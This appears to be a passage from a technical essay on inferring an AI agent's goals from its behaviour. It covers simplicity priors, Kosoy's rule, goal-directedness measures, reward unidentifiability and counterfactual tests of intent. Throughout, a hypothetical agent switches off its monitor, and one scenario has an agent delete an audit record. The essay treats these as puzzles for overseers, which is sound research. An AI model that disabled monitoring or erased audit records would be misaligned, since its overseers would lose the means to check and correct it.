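Simplicity is usually measured by description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. To turn lengths into probabilities, the observer gives each object a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced a prior of this kind in the 1960s.

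A prior that favours simple goals handles contrived ones well. Suppose an agent runs a thousand jobs and switches the monitor off on exactly those that the monitor slows down. A reward function for saving time might take 50 bits to write. One that rewards those thousand specific choices, without mentioning time, could take up to 1,000 bits. With lengths of 50 and 1,000 bits, the first is 2⁹⁵⁰ times as probable under the prior.

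However, no program can calculate K for every object, so anyone who applies the idea has to use a cruder measure of length.

### Kosoy's rule

A short description isn't enough, because the simplest reward function of all is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy adds a second requirement, that the agent's behaviour must serve the goal unusually well. Her rule belongs to a larger plan for AI safety, which *PreDCA* outlines, in which an AI works out its user's utility function and picks policies that maximise it. For an agent with policy π, the rule is

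P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr_{π′∼ξ}[ E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π) ].

- U is a candidate utility function, and P(U) is the probability that it is the agent's.
- 2^−K(U) is the simplicity prior. It favours goals with short descriptions.
- ξ is a probability distribution over policies, and π′ is a policy drawn from it at random.
- E(U | π) is how much of U the agent's policy can be expected to achieve, averaged over the ways the world might be. E(U | π′) is the same quantity for the random policy.
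- The denominator is therefore the chance that a random policy would serve U at least as well as the agent's does.

Kosoy measures the agent's intelligence relative to U by the negative logarithm of that chance, written g. If one random policy in 1,024 would do as well, g is 10 bits. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, so g is 0 and the denominator does not raise that goal's score.

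Suppose an agent runs ten jobs and can switch off the monitor for any of them. The monitor slows five of the jobs by four minutes each and doesn't affect the rest. The agent switches it off for the five slow jobs and leaves it on for the others. Under a random policy, which decides each job by a fair coin toss, all 1,024 possible patterns of choices are equally likely.

| Candidate goal | Patterns that serve it at least as well | g |
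| --- | --- | --- |
| Save time | 32 | 5 bits |
| Be unmonitored | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| Save time, but otherwise keep the monitor on | 1 | 10 bits |

If "save time" and "be unmonitored" take equally long to describe, the rule makes the first about 20 times more probable. The third goal has five more bits of g than "save time", so it is more probable if its extra clause takes fewer than five bits to write. Under this rule, a goal's description can grow by one bit for each bit of competence this adds without making the goal less probable.

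The rule formalises charity about an agent's competence, but not about its aims. It gives a goal more weight the better the agent would be at pursuing it, though it doesn't require the agent to be optimal. Harm appears in neither K(U) nor the denominator, so harmless goals get no extra weight. This matters when an agent does damage by accident. Suppose it misreads a file path and deletes the one folder among thousands that held the audit record. "Wants the audit record gone" and "wants to free some disk space" are both short, but hardly any random policy would have achieved the first, while deleting almost any folder would have served the second. The rule therefore favours the sinister goal. A second accident elsewhere on the disk would weaken that reading, but an observer judging a single incident doesn't have that evidence.

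### A simplified version and its difficulties

Three scholars working under the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to turn Kosoy's ideas into an AI design in *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022). The AI has a separately trained model of the world. One program, the "Agentometer", searches that model for the human operator and estimates the operator's policy. Another, the "Utiliscope", uses the simplicity prior and g to convert the estimate into a probability distribution over utility functions. The AI then searches for actions that score highly under the inferred utility function.

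The scholars expected this to cope with human error. If a person sometimes acts against their own interests, the Utiliscope can lower its estimate of their competence, which should carry a smaller penalty than adding strange exceptions to their goals. They doubted that a bit of simplicity and a bit of competence should count equally, and suggested testing on simple agents to find the right ratio. They also thought the weight for competence should eventually fall as g rises, because people are intelligent but not perfect. They built only a toy version, with very small sets of policies, worlds and utility functions.

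They acknowledged two problems. To calculate g, the program must locate the operator inside the world model and test how other policies would do in its place, but nobody knew how to find such a component in a neural network. The program might also pick out the wrong agent. Chess programs, evolution and thermometers may all score as more intelligent than a person on this measure and have simpler goals, so the program needs a very reliable way to recognise the operator.

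Choosing which worlds to test the agent in is also difficult. If the tests start from the present, an agent that is about to die will look incompetent whatever its policy. If they use a simplicity prior over worlds, agents that do well in extremely simple, unrealistic worlds will look brilliant. People may also not have utility functions, and the method could then return a simple function whose best outcomes the operator would reject. Since the program measures simplicity in the world model's concepts, which may be unlike human ones, it could favour goals that people would find bizarre.

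The last two difficulties matter most for inferring intent because better engineering, such as a faster search for short goals, wouldn't remove them. They concern whether the shortest goal is actually the agent's goal.

### Whether there is a goal at all

The simplest description of some behaviour may not mention a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that pursues a goal. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is borderline, since the rule "heat when cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go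 is simpler to state than the huge list of numbers that makes up its mechanism.

With equal prior odds for the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the goal-based explanations give to the behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device rules. Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. An agent was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes took a wrong step. The table gives the negative log of M_d and M_g for six paths. The lower number marks the better explanation.

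| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

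The slow path still looks like an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, and a device would rarely have got there. The agent that changed its mind looks like an agent only if the observer allows for changes of goal. Otherwise, its score is 92.1, worse than the device's.

The wall-following path is the closest to the monitor case. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle's moves better than the goal of avoiding walls, which an onlooker might attribute to it. Similarly, "terminate any background process" may predict an AI agent's behaviour better than any value it places on minutes or privacy. Seeing the agent terminate processes that neither slowed nor monitored it would support this explanation. The researchers chose the four goals and the one small family of devices used in these tests. The results therefore show that the comparison works when the lists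 of goals and devices are good, but they provide little evidence about large models.

Orseau and colleagues also found a problem in using Kolmogorov complexity for the comparison. A device's program can include a general procedure for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. They considered a prior that also penalizes computing time. But this would penalize the time devices spend planning and not the time agents spend, so everything may start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

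### Measuring how strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. For each level of success that a policy could have at a goal U, they find the most random policy that reaches it. In the settings where they compute the measure, these are the noisily rational policies from the theory of noisy choice, one for each degree of rationality β. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better than chance the best of these policies predicts the agent:

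MEG(U) = max over β of the average of Σ [ ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n) ].

Here n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. For example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average log probability is −0.50 under the best model and −0.69 under chance, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

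An agent that switches off a monitor in eight runs out of ten gets a MEG score of 0.19 for both the goal of saving time and the goal of being unmonitored. It also scores 0.19 for the goal of keeping the monitor on, because MEG scores reliably defeating a goal the same as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance would fix this last result.

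The tie between speed and privacy is harder to break. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. They consider this an advantage because an observer can detect an agent's long-term goals without waiting for the distant future. But the decision to switch off affects the running time only through the state of the monitor. An agent that cares only about time will therefore always score at least as high for controlling the monitor as for controlling the time, so an observer can't use MEG to distinguish its aim from its means.

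They tested the measure in a windy grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to below 0.01. They then measured optimal policies while enlarging the goal region. MEG was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Their explanation for the overall drop is that when many policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. Kosoy's denominator is based on the same idea.

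Searching for the utility function with the highest MEG, instead of using the true one, gave a score above 32 for every size of goal region. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares. The search is therefore useful for detecting that an agent has some goal, but biased for identifying which one, because the agent's real reward covered the whole region. Kosoy's rule is also biased towards narrow goals, and K(U) counteracts this bias only if the narrow goal takes longer to describe.

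MEG also depends on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy looks perfectly directed at its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, MEG can be misleadingly low.

### The monitor and the choice of language

In the original monitor example, preferring the simplest goal does not decide between "wants speed" and "wants to be unmonitored". The first sets w, the value of a saved minute, to 1 and m, the value of being unmonitored, to 0. The second sets w to 0 and m to 1, so each goal has one non-zero number. A third possible agent would rather keep the monitor on but cares more about saving four minutes. Its goal needs two non-zero numbers, w = 1 and m = −3, so a preference for simplicity ranks it below the other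 two, even though it is the only one that places some value on oversight.

An observer could break the tie by writing the goals out in full, but the result would depend on the language used. If "minute" is a basic term and "monitored" needs a definition (a process that records the agent's activity for people to inspect), speed is the simpler goal. In a language built around processes and their states, "monitor off" may be a single flag, while elapsed time requires a clock and a subtraction.

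Defenders of description length usually reply with the *invariance theorem*. Under this theorem, the lengths of a goal's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Orseau and colleagues add that the bias in a Solomonoff prior quickly vanishes as the observer sees more behaviour. They also accept that the answer should depend partly on the observer, whose background knowledge and computing power may legitimately influence the prior.

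The reply works for prediction. If the choice of language gives a false hypothesis a 30-bit advantage over the true one, that advantage is gone once the false hypothesis's predictions have done 30 bits worse. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity cannot by itself identify the right combination of planner and reward, and the monitor example shows why more observation may not help. As long as the monitor always slows the job, an agent in a hurry and an agent escaping the monitor behave alike, so observation never changes the odds that the choice of language set between the two hypotheses.

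## The view that every goal that fits should be kept

If nothing in the record separates an agent in a hurry from one escaping its monitor, an observer can decline to choose between them. On this view, the observer keeps every intent compatible with the record (the feasible set) and asserts only what is true of all of them. Lewis allowed his interpreter to do the same when several interpretations of Karl did equally well. The observer will often have to say "I don't know", but will never report an aim that came from a tie-breaker instead of the agent's behaviour.

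In the monitor example, w is the value of a saved minute and m is the value of being unmonitored. If a competent, well-informed agent switches the monitor off once, the intents that fit are those with w ≥ 0 and 4w + m ≥ 0. Suppose the agent's next job takes 10 minutes with the monitor on and 5 with it off. Switching it off is then worth 5w + m more than leaving it on. That equals (4w + m) + w, and neither part can be negative, so the agent will switch the monitor off under every intent that fits, except w = 0 and m = 0, where it doesn't care either way. The observer can predict this without knowing why the agent acts.

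Suppose instead that the job takes 11 minutes with the monitor off. The agent then gains from switching it off only if m ≥ w. The agent in a hurry (w = 1, m = 0) leaves the monitor on, as does the agent that prefers it on but would switch it off to save four minutes (w = 1, m = −3). The agent escaping the monitor (w = 0, m = 1) switches it off. Because these goals lead to different choices, the set supports no prediction, and an observer who makes one must be relying on some further assumption.

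Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general condition. Let R* be the agent's true reward function, f(R) what an observer with unlimited data would see if the reward function were R, and g(R) the answer to the observer's question. The data settle the question if, for every R,

f(R) = f(R*) implies g(R) = g(R*).

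The condition holds when the question is what the agent will do with the 5-minute job. It fails when the question is what the agent will do with the 11-minute job, or whether m is positive. So the same evidence can be enough to answer one question but too ambiguous to answer another. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what each kind of data leaves undetermined, rather than adding assumptions until only one reward function remains, as researchers often do.

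### What perfect rationality leaves open

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer sees its whole policy. Even then, many reward functions fit. Some of them express the same wants in different numbers. If R fits, so does αR + c for any positive α and any constant c. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because multiplying changes only the units and the agent collects the constant whatever it does. (The constant has no effect because the agent in their model never stops acting. If it could end its task, a bonus for every further step would give it a reason to carry on.) Amin and Singh argue that observers can ignore this kind of ambiguity. It doesn't matter in the monitor example, since a positive multiplier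 can't change the sign of m, and a constant bonus cancels out of any comparison between "on" and "off".

No experiment can rule out a reward that is zero everywhere either. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it identifies the reward of every agent that wants something, whatever answer it gives for an agent that wants nothing.

*Potential shaping* is harder to dismiss. Skalse and colleagues let a reward depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. An observer can then assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and define a new reward function:

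R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is again the discount on later rewards. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses that potential on its next step. Over a whole path, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. So the new function ranks all plans in the same order as the old one.

Take two states, "monitor on" and "monitor off", with γ = 0.9, Φ(on) = 0 and Φ(off) = 10.

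| Step | R₁ | Shaping term | R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On, stays on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On, switches off | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Off, stays off | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Off, switches on | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Under R₁, the agent earns 1 for each step that begins with the monitor off. Under R₂, it earns nothing for those steps, but gets 9 for switching the monitor off and loses 9 for switching it back on. If the monitor is on, switching it off for good is worth 9 under both rewards, either as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on under R₁ or all at once under R₂. An observer might say that the first agent likes working unmonitored and the second likes disabling monitors, but the two will always behave the same way. R₁ satisfies a rule that forbids any reward for the act of disabling a monitor, and R₂ doesn't, so nobody could use behaviour to check whether an agent's reward follows that rule.

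Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so moving the agent to a different one doesn't help distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state the agent is in, which excludes a reward for the act of switching.

When an action's outcome is random, even more goals fit the agent's behavior. Suppose that restarting the computer leaves the monitor off half the time. One agent values a restart at 2 if the monitor stays off and 0 if it comes back, and another has those values reversed. Both expect 1 from a restart, so they behave alike. But on a machine where a restart always leaves the monitor off, the first expects 2 and the second 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average rewards we assign to the actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in a new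 environment, some reward function has exactly those averages and still fits everything the agent did in the old one. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, not only on the state and the action.

The remaining ambiguity comes from choices the agent never had to make. Amin and Singh's example is an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. The two explanations fit equally well until someone moves the walls. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that it values y, and in a third, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental* unidentifiability because experiments can remove it, unlike the other kinds.

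All these ambiguities arise even when the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. If the observer is unsure how rational the agent is, the feasible set becomes far larger.

### Attributing goals and beliefs together

Amin and Singh also assume that the agent understands its environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop that assumption and attribute a goal and beliefs to the agent together. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else designed for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows everything about the robot's outward behaviour, including the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor readings.

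The theorist then invents an environment that takes in the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, hidden from the robot, that marks whether the robot has succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this a *teleo-environment*. It represents both what the robot believes about its surroundings and what it wants to happen there, and it need not resemble the robot's actual surroundings. The theorist may attribute a teleo-environment to the robot if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding in it at least once.

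Every system admits at least one such attribution, though it may be trivial. If a system believes that nothing it does affects its chance of success, for instance, then whatever it does is optimal. McGregor and colleagues also asked when an attribution fully specifies the behaviour, so that only one policy is optimal for it. They proved that this is possible for deterministic systems and no others:

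- If a policy sometimes picks one action and sometimes another, and this is optimal, then always picking one of them would do just as well. The mixed policy is therefore never the only optimal one.
- If a policy is deterministic, the theorist can invent an environment in which the first departure from that exact behaviour ends all hope of success. The policy is then the only optimal one.

A suitable goal and set of beliefs determine an agent's behaviour, but many very different goals and beliefs can specify the same policy. In the monitor example, one permissible reading is that the agent believes it will fail forever unless it terminates that process at that moment. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a reading would ever be useful, but their framework offers no way to rank readings. They suspect that a ranking would have to draw on the limits on what real agents can compute. They regard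 having many readings as a strength, because on Dennett's view the intentional stance is something an observer chooses to take. That is reasonable for a theory of what agents are, but it doesn't help an observer who needs to know whether this agent wants to escape oversight.

Their result is also a problem for Orseau and colleagues' attempt to tell agents from devices. Any deterministic behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, so behaviour alone can't separate the two. Orseau and colleagues could separate them because they had fixed short lists of goals and devices in advance. Random behaviour doesn't show that a system has no goal, either. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give the example of an absent-minded driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. Such a driver can do better by turning off at random than by following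 any deterministic rule.

Beliefs are hard to read from actions even when the goal is known. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent whose first step has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to environment X. Otherwise the step fails and leads to environment Y. The agent can't tell which environment it is in. It would need action A to succeed in X and action B to succeed in Y. It should take B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. An observer who sees it take B would naturally conclude that it believes it is in Y, even though its evidence favours X by nine to one.

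*World Models in Pieces* (2026) contains a related proof about agents that perform badly. An observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy performs well, and may then mistake that model for what the agent believes.

### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

An observer could also fix the goal and leave the beliefs open, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) do in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises a utility Y between 0 and 1 that the observer can measure. They also assume that the agent does this using a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in one environment and tries to predict what the agent will do after something changes.

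The main assumption is *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each of its decisions there. Grounding is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. But a grounded agent may still be wrong about why its decisions have those results, and the observer can't see what the agent believes about the causes.

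Bellot and colleagues distinguish two levels of predictability. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every model the agent might have. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability is enough for safety when the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

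Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common kinds, which nobody can observe directly:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure level | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Among patients who were already at level 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. One might predict from this that the AI will choose treatment 1.

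But the AI may believe that a hidden trait caused both those patients' blood pressure and their good response, in which case the drug won't make other patients respond as they did. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both fit everything the AI has seen. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of patients after they take the drug, and treatment 0 works for 20 percent. In the second, those figures are 40 percent and 80 percent.

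Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Let z be the value that the change forces on some variable, here blood pressure at level 1, and let c be whatever else the agent knows about the case. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

u_d p_d / (p_d + h_d) > (u_d* p_d* + h_d*) / (p_d* + h_d*).

- p_d is how often z occurred together with c, without any interference, when the agent chose d.
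- u_d is the average utility in those cases.
- h_d is the share of cases where the agent chose d and z didn't occur, out of all the cases where it chose d. The data don't show how these would have turned out if someone had forced z on them.
- The first fraction is the worst result the agent could expect from d. Its numerator gives the unseen cases a utility of zero, and its denominator treats all of them as cases where c would have held, which makes the average as low as possible.
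- The second fraction is the best result the agent could expect from d*. Its numerator adds h_d*, as if every unseen case would have gone perfectly.

So the observer can rule out d* only if the worst case for some alternative beats the best case for d*. The more often z occurred in the data, the fewer unseen cases there are and the easier this condition is to meet.

In the medical example there is no further context c, so both denominators equal 1. Forty percent of patients had blood pressure at level 1, which leaves 60 percent unseen. Treatment 1 worked for level 1 patients who made up 40 percent of the total, so its worst case is 0.4 and its best is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Treatment 0 worked for 20 percent, so its worst case is 0.2 and its best is 0.8. To rule out a treatment, the observer needs the other treatment's worst case to exceed its best case. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment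 0 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 1. Neither is positive, so the AI might prefer either treatment. The data still give the observer some information, since both differences would be −1 without them.

An agent that works on computers could present the same difficulty. Suppose it has seen the monitor off only when an administrator turned it off, and the jobs run at those times finished quickly. The agent may believe that the monitor slows jobs down, or that administrators turn it off only for short jobs. Its record so far would be the same under either belief, but which one it held would affect how it acted once it could operate the switch itself.

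### How the assumptions change the bounds

Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example under several other assumptions. In the table below, a positive number in the first column would rule out treatment 0, and a positive number in the second would rule out treatment 1.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0, at worst | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1, at worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
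| The AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90 percent of the time when the real one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues its own measure, with no known link to the real one | −1 | −1 |

The last row matters most for judging intent. The observer in this framework starts out knowing what the agent wants, and without that knowledge the bounds show nothing. But an observer who knows that the agent's aim is at least close to the measured one can still learn something from its behaviour.

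The framework also covers an agent that only approximately maximises utility. The observer can then exclude a decision only if the worst case for another decision beats its best case by some margin, which makes decisions harder to exclude. Knowledge of the causal structure makes them easier to exclude, because it tightens the bounds. An example is when both the observer and the AI know that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery once some measured variable is taken into account.

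How well the observer can describe the change also matters. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can rule out nothing from its behaviour so far, whatever the data. If the AI instead moves to an older population where 90 percent of patients have blood pressure at level 1, and it knows that figure but not the reason for it, the guaranteed bounds are −0.55 and −1. These again rule out neither treatment, although Bellot and colleagues note that they may be looser than necessary.

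### What the agent believes about harm and fairness

An observer may care more about whether the agent thinks it is hurting anyone than about its next decision. Bellot and colleagues say a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off under a default decision. The agent's expected harm is how much utility it believes people lose in this way. They conclude that behaviour partly constrains this belief. In the medical example, treatment 1 worked for every patient with blood pressure at level 1, so a grounded AI can't believe that it harmed any of them by choosing it over treatment 0. At level 0, each treatment worked for a third of the patients. The AI thinks treatment 1 harmed nobody at that level if it believes both treatments worked for the same third, but that it harmed a third of the patients if it believes the two groups didn't overlap.

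An observer can infer much less about whether an AI intends to be fair. Under the paper's definition, an AI intends to be fair with respect to an attribute such as race or gender if, according to its own model, changing a person's attribute would not change the expected utility of its decision. If a decision brings people in one group an average utility of 0.7, the AI may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

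### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

Someone who has to decide today whether to keep an agent running may find a set of possible intents unhelpful. A range from −0.4 to 0.8 for how much better the AI thinks treatment 1 is doesn't show which treatment it prefers, and a set that includes both "in a hurry" and "escaping the monitor" gives no reason to trust the agent or to stop it. This is why most methods pick one member of the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) criticises choosing by rules of thumb, such as the widest margin, because they generally have no justification outside the application that inspired them. It recommends the centroid, or average, of the set instead, since this minimises the average error.

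The average is a sensible choice for prediction, but it can mislead an observer who is checking an agent's aims. Suppose w can range from 0 to 1 and m from −1 to 1, and every compatible pair counts equally. The average value of m is then about 0.04, which would violate the constraint m ≤ 0. It is positive only because the condition 4w + m ≥ 0 excludes some pairs with negative m and none with positive m.

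Defenders of the whole set reply that the observer should shrink it with more varied evidence instead of picking from it. Each new environment adds constraints, and the feasible set keeps only the intents that satisfy all of them. Suppose the agent that switched off the monitor to save four minutes gets a job where doing so would save only one, and it leaves the monitor on. Then w + m ≤ 0, so m lies between −4w and −w. Every remaining intent has m ≤ 0, although the observer still doesn't know the exact value of w or m. If the agent had switched the monitor off again, the sign of m would have stayed open.

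Amin and Singh show that if the observer can build any environment, the number of experiments needed to estimate how much the agent values each state grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, to find its best and worst states. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state.

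They also tested a more realistic observer, who could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 if the observer had picked each maze expected to eliminate the most remaining reward functions, compared with 0.97 if the mazes were chosen at random.

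Later work supports the same reply. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to learn rewards that carry over to new tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert, with guarantees about how many demonstrations they need. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments.

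The reply depends on the observer knowing what the agent believes about each new environment. Amin and Singh's agent understands every maze it enters. McGregor and colleagues' theorist already knows how the robot would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so there is no more behaviour to observe, yet many combinations of goal and belief still fit. An observer who wants to learn about m by changing how long a job takes must therefore make sure the agent knows the new times.

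## The view that intent should be tested by changing outcomes

An observer who can change an agent's situation can learn about its intent from how it responds, as well as from what it has already done. If the agent switched the monitor off to save time, it should stop doing so once the job takes 6 minutes either way, but if it wanted to escape the monitor, it should still switch it off. On this view, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome, whatever the agent did, would have caused it to act differently.

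*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if her car were certain to burn anyway, but he wouldn't if the money were already his. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he foresaw both.

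### How people infer intentions

Researchers first used this idea to model people's moral judgements, which often depend on what someone was trying to do. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has suddenly stood up. We may blame the person who raised their hand more if they meant to hit the other person than if they only wanted to answer a question.

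Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, applied the idea to trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man called Hank can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. The model represents his choice as an *influence diagram*, which links a decision to its effects and those effects to the value the agent puts on them. It finds his intentions in three steps:

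1. Find the plan with the highest expected value for the agent, and the outcomes the agent can expect if it goes well.
2. Delete some of those outcomes from the diagram and find the best plan again.
3. If the best plan has changed, the agent intended the deleted outcomes, unless deleting only some of them would also have changed it.

If we delete the death on the side track, Hank's best plan is still to throw the switch, so he didn't intend that death. If we delete what happens to the five, he has no reason to throw it, so he intended to save them. In another version, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. Here Hank intends to hit the man but not to kill him, because the plan needs only the collision. People find throwing the switch less acceptable in this version, although the same number of people die.

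An observer doesn't know what Hank values, so the model starts with a prior over his desires and updates it by Bayes' rule. Under this prior, Hank probably means well. There is a 10 percent chance that he wants to kill as many people as possible and, if he doesn't, a 5 percent chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online, who read 11 versions of the side-track story with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. They said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he did it to spare those on the main track, and whether it was permissible. In every version, they were more likely to think he was trying to save people than to kill them. They were most likely to think he intended to kill when the switch saved no lives overall or sent the trolley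 towards his brother. The model's predictions matched the answers closely (R = 0.97), and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five did nearly as well (R = 0.95).

This is good evidence about how people attribute intentions, but it can't show that they attribute them correctly, since Hank is fictional. Their judgments also depend heavily on the presumption of good will. An agent in a hurry and an agent escaping its monitor would both switch the monitor off, so an observer who judged that case in the same way would be relying only on their prior assumption about the agent's intent.

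### From deleting outcomes to guaranteeing them

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, guarantee outcomes instead of deleting them. Under their definition, an agent that does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if O belongs to some set O′ for which

EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′ with O′ fixed as a would have left it), over the alternatives a′.

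EU is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own beliefs and values. The condition means that once the agent is sure of getting O′, some other action is at least as good as a. O′ must also be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes passes the test.

One of their examples shows why the definition needs both O′ and minimality. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. He gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance of jail (a number added here), planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis wouldn't plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. If only Sibella were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would plant it, so he doesn't intend hers. Guaranteeing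 both deaths would also stop him, but the set of both deaths isn't minimal because Rufus's death alone is enough. Without the minimality rule, Sibella's death would count as intended, and so would any other side effect added to the set.

Now suppose that Louis gets 50 units for each death. The bomb is still worth 80. If either death alone were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so he would still plant the bomb. Under a test that guaranteed one outcome at a time, he would count as intending neither. He would refrain only if both deaths were guaranteed, which would make doing nothing worth 100. The pair is now minimal, so he intends both deaths.

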